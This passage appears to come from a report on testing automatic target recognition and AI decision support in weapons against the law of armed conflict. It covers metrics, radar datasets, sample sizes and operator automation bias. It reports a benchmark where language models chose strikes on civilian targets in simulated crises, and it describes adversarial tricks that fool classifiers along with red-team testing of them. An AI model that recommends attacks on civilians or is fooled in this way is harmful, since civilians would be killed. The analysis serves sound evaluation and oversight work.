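
Testers need a rule for deciding whether the location an ATR system reports matches a labelled target. One common rule accepts any point within a set distance of the target's reference point. Another requires the reported region to overlap the labelled region by more than a set number of pixels.

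Suppose a system reports a tank 12 pixels from its labelled position. Testers score this as a correct detection if they allow an error of up to 15 pixels, but as both a miss and a false alarm if they allow only 10. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, the error is 3.6 metres, which could put the reported point on a car parked beside the tank.

The chapter notes that testers may relax the rule for a system that shows image regions to an operator. A point midway between two vehicles is good enough then, because the operator will see both. In an autonomous weapon, the warhead might land on that point. A rate measured under the looser rule therefore should not be applied to an autonomous weapon, even if the classifier is identical.

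Testers can also excuse the system for missing certain targets, such as those that are out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. This raises the reported detection rate, but a buyer who knows about the exclusions can allow for them. Excusing hard cases would be much more dangerous for a class such as "surrendering person", because the score would then leave out the people whom a weapon is most likely to kill by mistake.

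### The denominator of a false alarm rate

Besides dividing false alarms by frames, area or time, engineers can divide them by the angle of view or the number of pixels. The choice can make the same performance look very different. For example, a drone might film the ground below it for two hours at 30 frames a second and cover 100 square kilometres. Its classifier mistakes 20 objects for targets. Each object stays in view for five seconds and triggers a false alarm in every frame. Testers could count this as 20 mistaken objects or 3,000 false alarms.

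| Denominator | Counting each object once | Counting every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Per frame | 0.00009 | 0.014 |
| Per square kilometre | 0.2 | 30 |
| Per hour | 10 | 1,500 |

If the drone flew twice as fast over the same ground and made the same 20 mistakes, the number of mistakes per hour would double to 20, but the number per square kilometre would stay at 0.2. A supplier could therefore improve the hourly figure by flying slowly. A camera with four times as many pixels would cut the rate per pixel to a quarter if the number of mistakes stayed the same.

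When a camera looks towards the horizon, testers cannot work out how much ground is in view, so they use square degrees instead, a measure of how much of the field of view an object fills. According to *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997), a square degree covers about one square metre at a distance of 60 metres. At 3 kilometres it covers about 2,500 times as much, so it may take in a whole house.

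None of these rates is calculated per civilian. If every false alarm is a car, a rate of 0.2 per square kilometre means that the system misidentifies one car in five in a desert with one car per square kilometre, but one in 5,000 in a town with 1,000 per square kilometre. A limit on false alarms per square kilometre would therefore protect each car in the town much better than each car in the desert, where the system could attack a large share of the cars without exceeding the limit.

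Very low false alarm rates are also hard to verify. *Definitions and Performance Measures* calculates that confirming a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would require testers to establish what is on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which it says is not feasible. Connecticut covers about 14,000 square kilometres, so a system with that rate would raise only about 14 false alarms across the state. To score each detection, testers would have to know what was at that location. They have no such records outside a military compound, and a detection on a public road might be a civilian lorry, an army lorry on its way to the base, or an old tank on display outside an armoury.

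### Assigned targets and confusers

The US Air Force's COMPASE Center, which evaluates ATR systems, uses measures that are more relevant to the law. An operator picks an assigned target from the system's library, such as the T-72 tank. The system then gives a cue, or label, to each object it identifies as a T-72. The cue correct rate is the share of those cues that are right. Testers also place confusers in the scene, which are non-targets that resemble a target. The confuser rejection rate is the percentage of confusers that the system rejects.

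The confuser rejection rate comes closest to a legal concern, because it measures how the system treats objects that it could plausibly mistake for a target. The cue correct rate is a kind of predictive value, so it changes with the mix of objects in the test. But nothing in either definition requires the confusers to be civilian. Suppose testers put out 50 enemy troop carriers and 150 civilian tractors as confusers, and two systems each give 50 cues for the T-72:

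| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cues on T-72s | 40 | 40 |
| Cues on enemy troop carriers | 8 | 0 |
| Cues on civilian tractors | 2 | 10 |
| Cue correct rate | 80% | 80% |
| Confuser rejection rate | 95% | 95% |

Both systems have the same scores, but System B would attack five times as many tractors. In its eight other mistakes, System A would attack enemy vehicles that are probably lawful targets. The measures are useful for assessing distinction only if testers separately report results for civilian objects that resemble targets.

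The choice of confusers also affects test results. Higdon describes a false alarm rate calculated by dividing the number of false alarms by the number of confusers. Both systems above have a rate of 10/200, or 5%. If testers added 800 garden sheds that no system would mistake for a tank, the rate would fall to 1%, even though each system would still raise the same 10 false alarms.

Another COMPASE term that deserves wider use is "bad actors", meaning confusers that cause a disproportionate share of the mistakes for a particular assigned target. If ambulances were a bad actor for a certain rocket launcher, a commander would want to know before launching a weapon, even if the overall score was good.

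Most other ATR measures don't account for civilians at all, because a family car counts as clutter. Readers also can't tell from a report of performance in "high clutter" whether people were nearby. Ratches and colleagues say that trained observers grade clutter as low, medium or high by eye, after attempts to measure it failed. A scene full of boulders could therefore get the same grade as one full of cars.

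### MSTAR

Army laboratories knew early on that ATR systems did badly outside their training conditions. Ratches and colleagues review more than 75 systems and versions that the US Army had evaluated since the early 1980s. The early ones detected no more than 70% of targets even in low clutter, and they did significantly worse with new targets or surroundings.

In the 1990s, the US research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. It used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image and works at night and in bad weather. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) explain in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a system that compares new images with recorded examples can handle only the situations in its records. MSTAR's developers instead wanted to use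 models of the targets to predict how each one would look in a new situation. To test this, they needed images that differed from the reference data, and they called these differences extended operating conditions.

The public MSTAR radar images show ten types of military vehicle. In the standard test, researchers train a system on images taken with the radar pointed down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes extended tests that use three or four of the types and raise the test angle to 30 or 45 degrees. Other extended tests use a different version of the vehicle or add noise. Small changes can matter a lot in radar images. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, Dudgeon (1998) notes that open hatches, fuel drums and toolboxes all alter a tank's radar signature, and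 that turning the radar beam by a few degrees changes the pattern of bright and dark specks.

Neural networks now score about 99% on the standard test, but the test's ten vehicle types include no family cars, buses or ambulances. Even a perfect score is therefore almost no evidence that a system can distinguish civilian vehicles from military targets.

A target recognition network may not need to see a vehicle to identify it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on MSTAR images with a large central square blacked out, leaving only a 16-pixel border of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had shown in 2004 and 2005 that some systems were exploiting ground that appeared in both the training and test images. The vehicle does provide enough information,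 since a network in Shaya's experiment that was given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5%. But the usual 99% score does not show how much of that information a network has used.

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR, and presents a larger dataset built to replace it.

### New terrain, angles and sensors

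ATRNet-STAR contains 40 types of vehicle in five kinds of terrain, recorded at four downward angles and in two radar frequency bands. The published total is 194,324 images, although Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems. Liu and colleagues tested ten classification methods, changing one condition at a time between training and testing. The best result in each test was:

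| Change between training and testing | Training images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Different frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation (direction of the radio waves' vibration) | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Steeper downward angle | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Different terrain | 19,584 | 33.6% |
| Different sides of the vehicle | 18,636 | 29.0% |

Some of the drop probably came from having fewer training images. But the tests of polarisation and downward angle used the same number, and their results differ by more than 40 points. Changing these sensor settings lowered the results much less than changing the view or the terrain.

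For the terrain test, the networks learned from images taken on sandstone and bare soil, then had to recognise vehicles in a city, a factory and woodland. The ten methods scored between 12.9% and 33.6%. Shaya repeated the test with another training set-up and got 96.8% on unused images from the training terrain, but only 22.8% on the new terrain. Hiding the background raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the network had learned features of the training terrain that caused errors in the new one. But most of the loss remained. Buildings and trees can block a vehicle's radar echo or add echoes of their own, and hiding the background corrects neither problem.

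A larger training set did not solve the problem either. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. SARATR-X relied more heavily on the background than the ordinary network and scored 16.8% on the new terrain.

Another of Shaya's experiments is more worrying for distinction. A network's training data included images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle of 60 degrees, but images of the other ten types only at 15 degrees. The network correctly identified 9.0% of the test images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when it was trained without images of any type at 60 degrees. It labeled 89.5% of the ten types' test images as one of the other 30 types, partly because it had no way to answer "unknown". Every vehicle in ATRNet-STAR is civilian, so these mistakes confused one civilian vehicle with another. But a military library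 could easily contain tanks from every angle and buses from only a few, and a network trained on it might label some of the buses as tanks.

Liu and colleagues combined their 40 civilian types with MSTAR's ten military ones in a single test, in which the best method scored 85.2%. In that score, mistaking a van for a tank counts the same as mistaking one van for another. Even a separate score for telling civilian from military vehicles would be hard to interpret, because the two sets of images came from different radars about 30 years apart, and a network could learn to recognise the radar instead of the vehicle.

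### Camouflage

An enemy can change a vehicle's appearance more easily than it can change the terrain. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how camouflage affects a system that locates and names military vehicles in ordinary photographs. They trained it on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle, then tested it on seven of those types with 190 photographs without camouflage and 303 with foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

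The system's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for both naming a vehicle and drawing a box around it accurately, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles generally remained easy to see. The difficulty was telling similar ones apart. A weapon identifying vehicles from several kilometres away might do worse, and if testers didn't count missed targets under netting, the score would omit many of these failures.

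The researchers recovered part of the loss by using an AI image editor to add camouflage to the training photographs. When a quarter of the training images were edited this way, the score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the photographs instead raised it to 62.6, so some of the improvement came from training on partly hidden vehicles, even when the covering was unrealistic. The editor handled foliage and netting well but helped with multi-spectral covers only after the researchers adapted it using 14 pairs of images. It also sometimes enlarged or erased a gun barrel, and people had to discard the faulty images.

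Good performance on clear images does not reliably predict good performance on images where the target is obstructed. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found this by testing several versions of a widely used image model on 18 types of vehicle with five kinds of obstruction.

### Synthetic test images

Because collecting real images is expensive, developers also generate them by computer. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes 200 simulated desert images with five general vehicle classes and three military ones. In a simulation, developers know exactly what each object is, and they can put a school bus where no one would put a real one. They can also change one condition and keep the rest the same, which is almost impossible outdoors.

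Synthetic images are safer for training than for testing. Stein and colleagues trained their system partly on edited photographs but tested it on real ones, so unrealistic features in the edited photographs could lower the score but not inflate it. If the training and test images come from the same simulator, a system can learn that simulator's quirks and get a high score that poorly predicts its performance in the field.

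Simulated radar images differ considerably from real ones. Liu and colleagues say the differences are in the background, the way the target reflects radio waves, and the speckle. Researchers often simulate an obstruction by setting part of the image to zero. This looks quite different from a real obstruction, such as a tree in front of a truck, which hides some of the truck's echo but also reflects the radar beam.

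Researchers can measure the gap between simulated and real images by simulating scenes that have also been recorded. The SAMPLE dataset pairs real images of MSTAR vehicles with simulated ones, so they can train a classifier on the simulated images and test it on the real ones. However, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) warns that SAMPLE may have the same background problem as MSTAR.

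Simulated countryside contains only the objects its designers thought to include, which limits simulation as a way around the Connecticut problem. A computer could generate 14,000 square kilometres of countryside with every object correctly labelled, and a system might raise fewer than 14 false alarms there and appear to meet the requirement. But the designers might have left out objects such as an old tank outside an armoury.

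## Designing a test that could support a legal claim

A supplier might claim that its system mistakes no more than 1 in 1,000 buses for armoured vehicles in a particular environment. In traffic with 20 armoured vehicles and 200 buses, Trumbull's munition would need about that rate for 99% of its declarations to be right. The usual ATR measures cannot confirm the claim because they count false alarms per square kilometre, per hour or per confuser, and rarely per bus.

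### How many buses

Each bus that the sensor sees counts as one encounter, and the system makes a mistake if it declares the bus an armoured vehicle at any point. If the true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n independent encounters without a mistake is 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 1,000 buses. A supplier who reports 1,000 buses without a mistake has therefore shown rather little, since a system right at the limit would do as well more than a third of the time.

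For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The test needs about 3,000 buses without a single mistake. If the rules allow one mistake, the chance of passing also includes the n ways of making exactly one, and it falls to 5% only at about 4,700 buses. Allowing more mistakes makes the test longer but fairer to good systems:

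| Mistakes allowed | Buses needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,996 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,744 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,296 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,754 | 46% | 99% |

A system twice as good as claimed would probably fail all four tests, so a supplier needs one that is much better than claimed.

A system that passes at 95% confidence can still be much less than 95% likely to meet the limit. If 100 systems take the 2,996-bus test, 90 with error rates just over the limit and 10 with a rate of 1 in 10,000, on average about 4.5 of the bad systems and 7.4 of the good ones will pass. More than a third of the systems that pass will therefore be over the limit.

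### Frames from the same bus

If a system gets one frame of a bus wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too. A supplier whose camera records 20 frames of each of 150 buses therefore should not count the 3,000 frames as 3,000 independent trials.

If each frame's result has variance σ² and any two frames of the same bus have correlation ρ, the average over m frames has variance

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

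Without correlation, the variance would be σ²/m. Dividing the frame count by the factor in square brackets, called the design effect, gives the equivalent number of independent frames. With 20 frames per bus and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 3,000 frames are therefore equivalent to about 286 independent ones, and a perfect score on them supports a claim that the error rate is no more than about 1 in 95 frames. To match 3,000 independent frames, the supplier would need about 31,500 frames from 1,575 buses.

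Even that would support only a claim about frames. The claim should be about buses, because the people on a bus are in danger if the system gets any one frame wrong at the moment of attack. Supporting an error limit of about 1 in 1,000 buses takes a perfect score on 3,000 buses, however many frames each one provides. A perfect score on 150 buses supports a limit of about 1 in 50.

Results for different buses can also be correlated. If testers film 100 buses a day for 30 days, and the weather and light produce a correlation of just 0.05 between results from the same day, the design effect is 5.95. The 3,000 buses then provide about as much information as 500 independent ones, enough for an error-rate limit of roughly 1 in 170. Testers also have to estimate the correlation, which they can't do from a test without mistakes. They could lower the threshold until mistakes appear and see whether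 the mistakes cluster, although those at the real threshold may cluster differently.

### Confidence regions at very low false alarm rates

A system could meet the limit on buses by never declaring a target, so the claim also needs a minimum detection rate at the same threshold. Both rates are estimates. In *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Confidence Intervals and Regions*, Kerekes (2008) complains that researchers nearly always present them as precise values, and shows how to draw a confidence region around each point on a ROC curve. The method calculates the probability of each combination of the two rates, given the results, and adds combinations to the region, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities total 95%.

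In Kerekes's example, a detector examines 200 target pixels and 100,000 background pixels. At the strictest threshold, it finds 20 of the target pixels and raises one false alarm, a measured rate of 1 in 100,000. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000, a more than 200-fold range. At a looser threshold, where the detector raises 500 false alarms, the interval is roughly 0.46% to 0.55%. Relative to the measured rate, the intervals are widest at very low false alarm rates, which is where a weapon would have to operate.

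The true uncertainty is larger still, because the method treats every pixel as an independent trial, and neighbouring pixels on the roof of one bus are not independent. The region also overstates performance if the supplier picks the threshold after seeing the curve, because the point that looks best probably does so partly by chance.

### Rules fixed in advance

*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* recommends that suppliers register their research design beforehand and register any later updates to it. In its hypothetical example, an army requires a radar to detect small drones with at least 85% accuracy. The manufacturer trains the system only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee manipulates the data until the score is high enough. After buying the system, the army asks to see the research design, and the manufacturer refuses, citing trade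 secrets. In a hailstorm, the radar triggers too early and the army loses its base. The paper warns that such manipulation is very difficult or even impossible to discover afterwards.

For the bus claim, the registered design would specify whether a minibus is a bus, when an encounter begins and ends, and which environment, threshold and software version the claim covers. It would also specify the number of buses, the number of mistakes allowed, and the grounds for excluding an encounter. Otherwise, someone could turn a failed test into a pass by finding a reason afterwards, such as dust on the lens, to exclude the encounters that went wrong.

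An independent body should keep the test images sealed and tell the developer as little as possible beyond pass or fail. If a developer submits 20 versions that are all at the limit, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Versions tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure. But a developer who sees those mistakes can fix them without making the system any better on other buses. The body therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and replace any images it has revealed.

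The design also needs a stopping rule. Suppose testers plan to pass a system if it classifies 2,996 buses without a mistake, but it makes one, so they extend the test to 4,744 buses and allow one mistake. Either test alone would pass a system whose error rate is exactly at the limit 5% of the time. If that system can pass at either point, its chance of passing rises to 7.6%, and a third opportunity, at 6,296 buses, raises it to 9.4%. Testers can plan a second stage from the start, provided they set stricter pass criteria that keep the total chance of passing such a system at 5%.

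### Confusers and rare protected cases

An engineer choosing confusers will look for vehicles that are not shaped like the target but might still fool the system. A legal adviser might add vehicles that do share the target's shape but have a different legal status, such as a peacekeeping force's white armoured carriers, which are normally protected from attack. The adviser might also ask for armoured cash vans and buses with long pipes on the roof. The test should report the results for the adviser's vehicles separately.

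Testers need to oversample rare cases. If they film 3,000 vehicles as they pass and 2% are ambulances, the test includes 60 ambulances. Classifying all 60 correctly supports an error-rate limit of about 1 in 20, which is fifty times weaker than the claim for buses. To claim 1 in 1,000 for ambulances, testers need about 3,000 encounters with ambulances. They could film a smaller number of ambulances repeatedly, but encounters with the same ambulance would be correlated.

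Nobody can collect thousands of real examples of people surrendering. Actors can stage the gestures, but they will probably surrender more tidily than frightened soldiers do. When real examples are this scarce, the supplier should make a weaker claim or none.

### Whether the test resembles the war

The calculations treat the test buses as a random sample of the buses the weapon will meet. Testers can film plenty of buses on public roads in peacetime, but a bus in a war might have mattresses on the roof and tape across the windows, and travel at night without lights.

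Suppose 1% of wartime buses are of a kind missing from the test, and the system mistakes all of them for armoured vehicles. If the system errs on 1 in 1,000 of the rest, which is the limit, its overall error rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1 in 90. If the missing kind makes up just 0.1% of buses, the overall rate is still about twice the limit. A larger sample from the same roads would tighten the statistical bound but would not solve this problem. Somebody has to judge how much wartime traffic will differ from the test traffic and record the reasons, so that the weapons reviewers can challenge them.

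An adaptive enemy makes this judgment harder. If the enemy discovers that a pipe on the roof makes the classifier mistake a bus for a tank, it might fit pipes to buses to waste the attacker's munitions or provoke a massacre. The error rate for ordinary buses would then be irrelevant. Testers can hire a team to look for such tricks, with a stated amount of time and access to the system. Finding no tricks in 500 hours would be useful evidence, but testers could not convert it into an error rate, because the enemy may have more time or better ideas. DARPA's SABER programme funds this kind of testing. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract under the programme to develop evaluation software and take part in field tests of how well battlefield AI withstands attack.

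### Retesting after an update

An update can fix one mistake and introduce another, so a result for version 4 does not automatically apply to version 5. Repeating the full test would take 3,000 new buses each time, or 36,000 a year for a supplier who updates the system monthly. Rerunning the old images is easy and worth doing because it shows whether known failures have returned, but the developer may have trained the new version on them.

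Testers can save some work by running both versions on the same new footage and examining the buses on which they disagree. The new error rate cannot exceed the old one plus the share of buses that only the new version gets wrong. But if the old version barely met the limit, there is no room for new mistakes, and showing that they are very rare takes thousands of buses again. A contract could reduce this work by limiting how often the supplier may change the classifier. It could also require a full test whenever the training data, sensor or threshold changes.

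### Testing the operators too

People may not catch a decision-support system's mistakes, so Shoker and Dorsey want tests of the system and its users together, including the interface that displays its outputs. They argue that companies mostly test models in controlled, static conditions to compare them with competitors, and that these tests reveal little about how staff behave when they have seconds to judge each output. The leading labs' safety tests do not cover the law of armed conflict or military decision support. Shoker and Dorsey also think that tuning language models to engage users can encourage people to defer to them. They want states to prove before deployment that the system and its users together can comply with the law.

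Shoker and Dorsey give an example of a test that measured the wrong thing. The Pentagon reported that, in an army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%, but they point out that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. The exercise could have measured accuracy too if its organisers had planted known errors in the information and counted how many the staff found.

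In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested reliance on machine advice more directly. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public in nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong in half of the experimental conditions that included it.

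The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when told that this was still under way. For the public the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, so what they were told about the adviser made almost no difference. In the easier trials, where the right answer was visible, the public switched to wrong AI advice 9% of the time. If that is a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, and about half of the advice was wrong, people switched to the wrong answer after nearly one in five wrong recommendations, which is the rate needed for an error budget.

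Military education may have helped the cadets, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets had less reason to change their answers because they correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with the public's 52%. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

Operators can also wrongly reject a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

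The choice of participants affects the results too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their jobs, and where studies did find bias among such experts, the evidence was much weaker. A military test should therefore use the people who will operate the system, working at the pace they will keep in practice, and should test them at both the start and the end of a night shift.

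Realistic mistakes are harder to arrange. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently very accurate, so an adviser that is wrong half the time is a poor substitute for a good classifier. If an operator checks one bus a minute and the classifier misidentifies 1 in 1,000, the operator will encounter a mistake about once every 17 hours. Testers have to plant extra mistakes to get results in a reasonable time, but if they plant too many, operators will become suspicious and catch more than they normally would.

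The sample-size problem also applies to testing operators. If they miss 10 of 100 planted mistakes, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the upper 95% bound is about 16%. With 16% instead of 10% in the error budget described earlier, misidentification would use up nearly the whole allowance of 0.1 wrongful attacks per mission. The bound is higher still if a few operators account for most of the misses, because one person's decisions are correlated, as are frames of the same bus.

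### Scoring language models on the law

Other researchers have tried to score legal compliance directly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested three language models in 90 simulated crises, 30 for each model. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations, and strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. The crisis was the same each time except for its setting, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

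The benchmark has four metrics. Two count the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets per simulation. The other two use a casualty value for each target, averaged from three historical attacks: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The third metric averages this value over the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose, and the fourth is based on the most harmful strike in each simulation.

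| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian targets. The differences in dual-use strikes were not statistically significant, and the region made little difference to civilian strikes. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an escalation that would not have appeared in a test with a single decision per model.

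The paper acknowledges that half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that it has no human baseline. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. For distinction, a bigger limitation is that the list labelled the targets, so a model that chose "refugee camp" had not mistaken it for a barracks. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model will choose to attack civilians, which matters for software that proposes plans, but not whether it can recognise them. Thirty simulations are also too few to rule out such attacks, because a model that attacked no civilian target in 30 runs could still do so in almost 10% of runs.

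*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945 and annotated by military law experts. Its compliance score is the share of legally constrained decisions in which the model's recommendation is lawful. Small models suited to field hardware made unlawful recommendations in nearly 70% of these decisions, while the best commercial models did far better. Asking models to reason step by step reduced violations. The scenarios require more legal judgment than a list of labelled targets, but the score still depends on the experts' annotations, just as a classifier's score depends on its labels.

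### ASIMOV

DARPA's ASIMOV programme aimed to build benchmarks for the ethics of autonomous weapons. The agency invited bids in January 2024, and that December DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations to develop measures of how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a system is to handle it. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a two-phase, 24-month programme, which would end around December 2026 if it began with that announcement. DARPA does not appear to have announced the programme's completion, its cancellation or any final results.

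*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published benchmark that seems to come from the ASIMOV programme. It credits DARPA with the funding but does not name ASIMOV. Its co-authors include staff of Kitware, which has a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract, and of the simulation company Duality, Kitware's partner on the programme.

REBAR starts from five principles, that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and breaks them down into 135 measurements that a simulation can record. Distinction is not one of the five, though several of the measurements bear on it. Each measurement has an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100. In the vehicle-detection example, this depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day, so it is really a measure of visibility. The easiest of these conditions sets the difficulty of the run. A system that passes gets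 that difficulty as its score, with a small adjustment for how well it did. To pass, it must detect the vehicle in half of the frames with a confidence above 0.35, a much looser standard than any threshold considered here for an attack.

REBAR's scoring can also mislead. In a worked example, a system passes three measurements with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and its overall score is the lowest of these, 30. On a second run it fails the easiest measurement. The score excludes that failure, so it rises to 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100% to 66%, but anyone comparing only the scores would prefer the worse run.

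Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searches for targets such as mobile radars. Across 215 configurations, the drone was good at classifying civilians, enemy forces and other objects, and it usually completed its mission. But the confidence figure showed that it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this problem, because the drone recognised the civilians and marked the targets anyway.

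A team at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, has worked on combining several ethical measurements into one score. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) assume that adequate measurements already exist and set the weight of each by how much its results vary across simulations. They reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, they do little to distinguish the options and should count for less. This may help a computer choose between plans, and the team leaves the final choice to a commander. The method would be perverse as a test of legal compliance, because a weapon that killed many civilians in every scenario would reduce the weight of civilian deaths in its own score.

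## Turning feasible precautions into limits on use

A commander can rarely improve a classifier between missions, but can limit where, when, against which targets and in what conditions a force uses it. These limits define the weapon's operating envelope and are among the feasible precautions that Article 57 requires. Engineers can turn many of these precautions into settings and functions that testers can check.

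### A requirement for each part of verification

Article 57 does not specify how to carry out the four parts of verification that Sari identifies. The table gives one possible requirement for each, with invented numbers.

| Part of verification | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Two different kinds of sensor must both indicate a target | Show both sensors 3,000 buses and count those that both misidentify |
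| Assessing reliability | The latest observation of a building must be less than 30 days old | Plant out-of-date records and count how many the system rejects |
| Legal characterisation | The weapon accepts only target types that a named officer has approved for this area and date | Load an expired approval and check that the weapon refuses to launch |
| Confirming the object | After losing track for two seconds, the weapon must identify the object again or abort | Swap the target for a similar vehicle behind a building |

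Denmark's military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent ones. Copies of the same report in three databases are not independent. Voss (2025) explains in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* what each type lacks. A photograph cannot show the inside of a building, and an intercepted conversation reveals only what the speaker believes. If the vehicle in a blurry image could be either a missile support vehicle or a large van, a military radar signal from the same coordinates would help identify it. An analyst who starts with the radar signal may need a photograph to discover the block of flats next door.

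A maximum age is necessary because a photograph records a single moment. Suppose 2% of the military buildings in a region pass into civilian use each year. After ten years, about 18% of the labels that were once correct will be wrong, however good the classifier is. To keep that figure below 1%, the observations must be less than about six months old. If an army returns 10% of its borrowed lorries to civilian use every hour, the same 1% threshold requires observations of lorries to be less than six minutes old. Age should be measured from the date of the observation, because correcting a spelling mistake in a ten-year-old record doesn't make its information newer.

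Engineers can test whether the weapon complies with an officer's legal approval, but not whether the approval is right. The approval needs an expiry date because the facts that justify it can change. In an example from the British manual, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere.

The last requirement covers mistakes that even a perfect classifier would not prevent. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 420 metres in 30 seconds, so it can reach a junction full of other lorries while the weapon's view is blocked. Norway's manual says that attackers who lose sight of a person must identify that person again. The weapon also needs an abort function that works until a set time before impact, such as three seconds. Testers can measure this by sending the abort command at different points in the dive.

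### A duty that continues after launch

In NATO's targeting process, headquarters staff validate a target from a folder of intelligence, sometimes weeks before the attack. A person or system must later match the folder to the actual building or vehicle. The Danish and Norwegian manuals therefore say that putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify it. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the Iran war likewise says that verification continues through the execution of the attack. Forces have less time to verify a target that appears unexpectedly, but the legal standard is the same.

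The continuing duty is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, which choose their targets after launch. The ICRC says the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, since people must make the legal assessments and have no part in choosing the target afterwards. The user must therefore ensure before activation that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

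Sari holds that nobody can finish verifying targets at launch. If only people may verify targets, and they must finish before launch, no autonomous weapon could comply with the duty to verify, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't accept. Sari concludes that a machine may do the rest of the verification if it meets the standard the law requires of people.

The two positions are closer than this suggests. The ICRC also says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. It wants users to be able to monitor and deactivate a weapon, and weapons without that option to destroy or neutralise themselves. Both sides want safeguards after launch, but they disagree about how much the machine's own check can justify.

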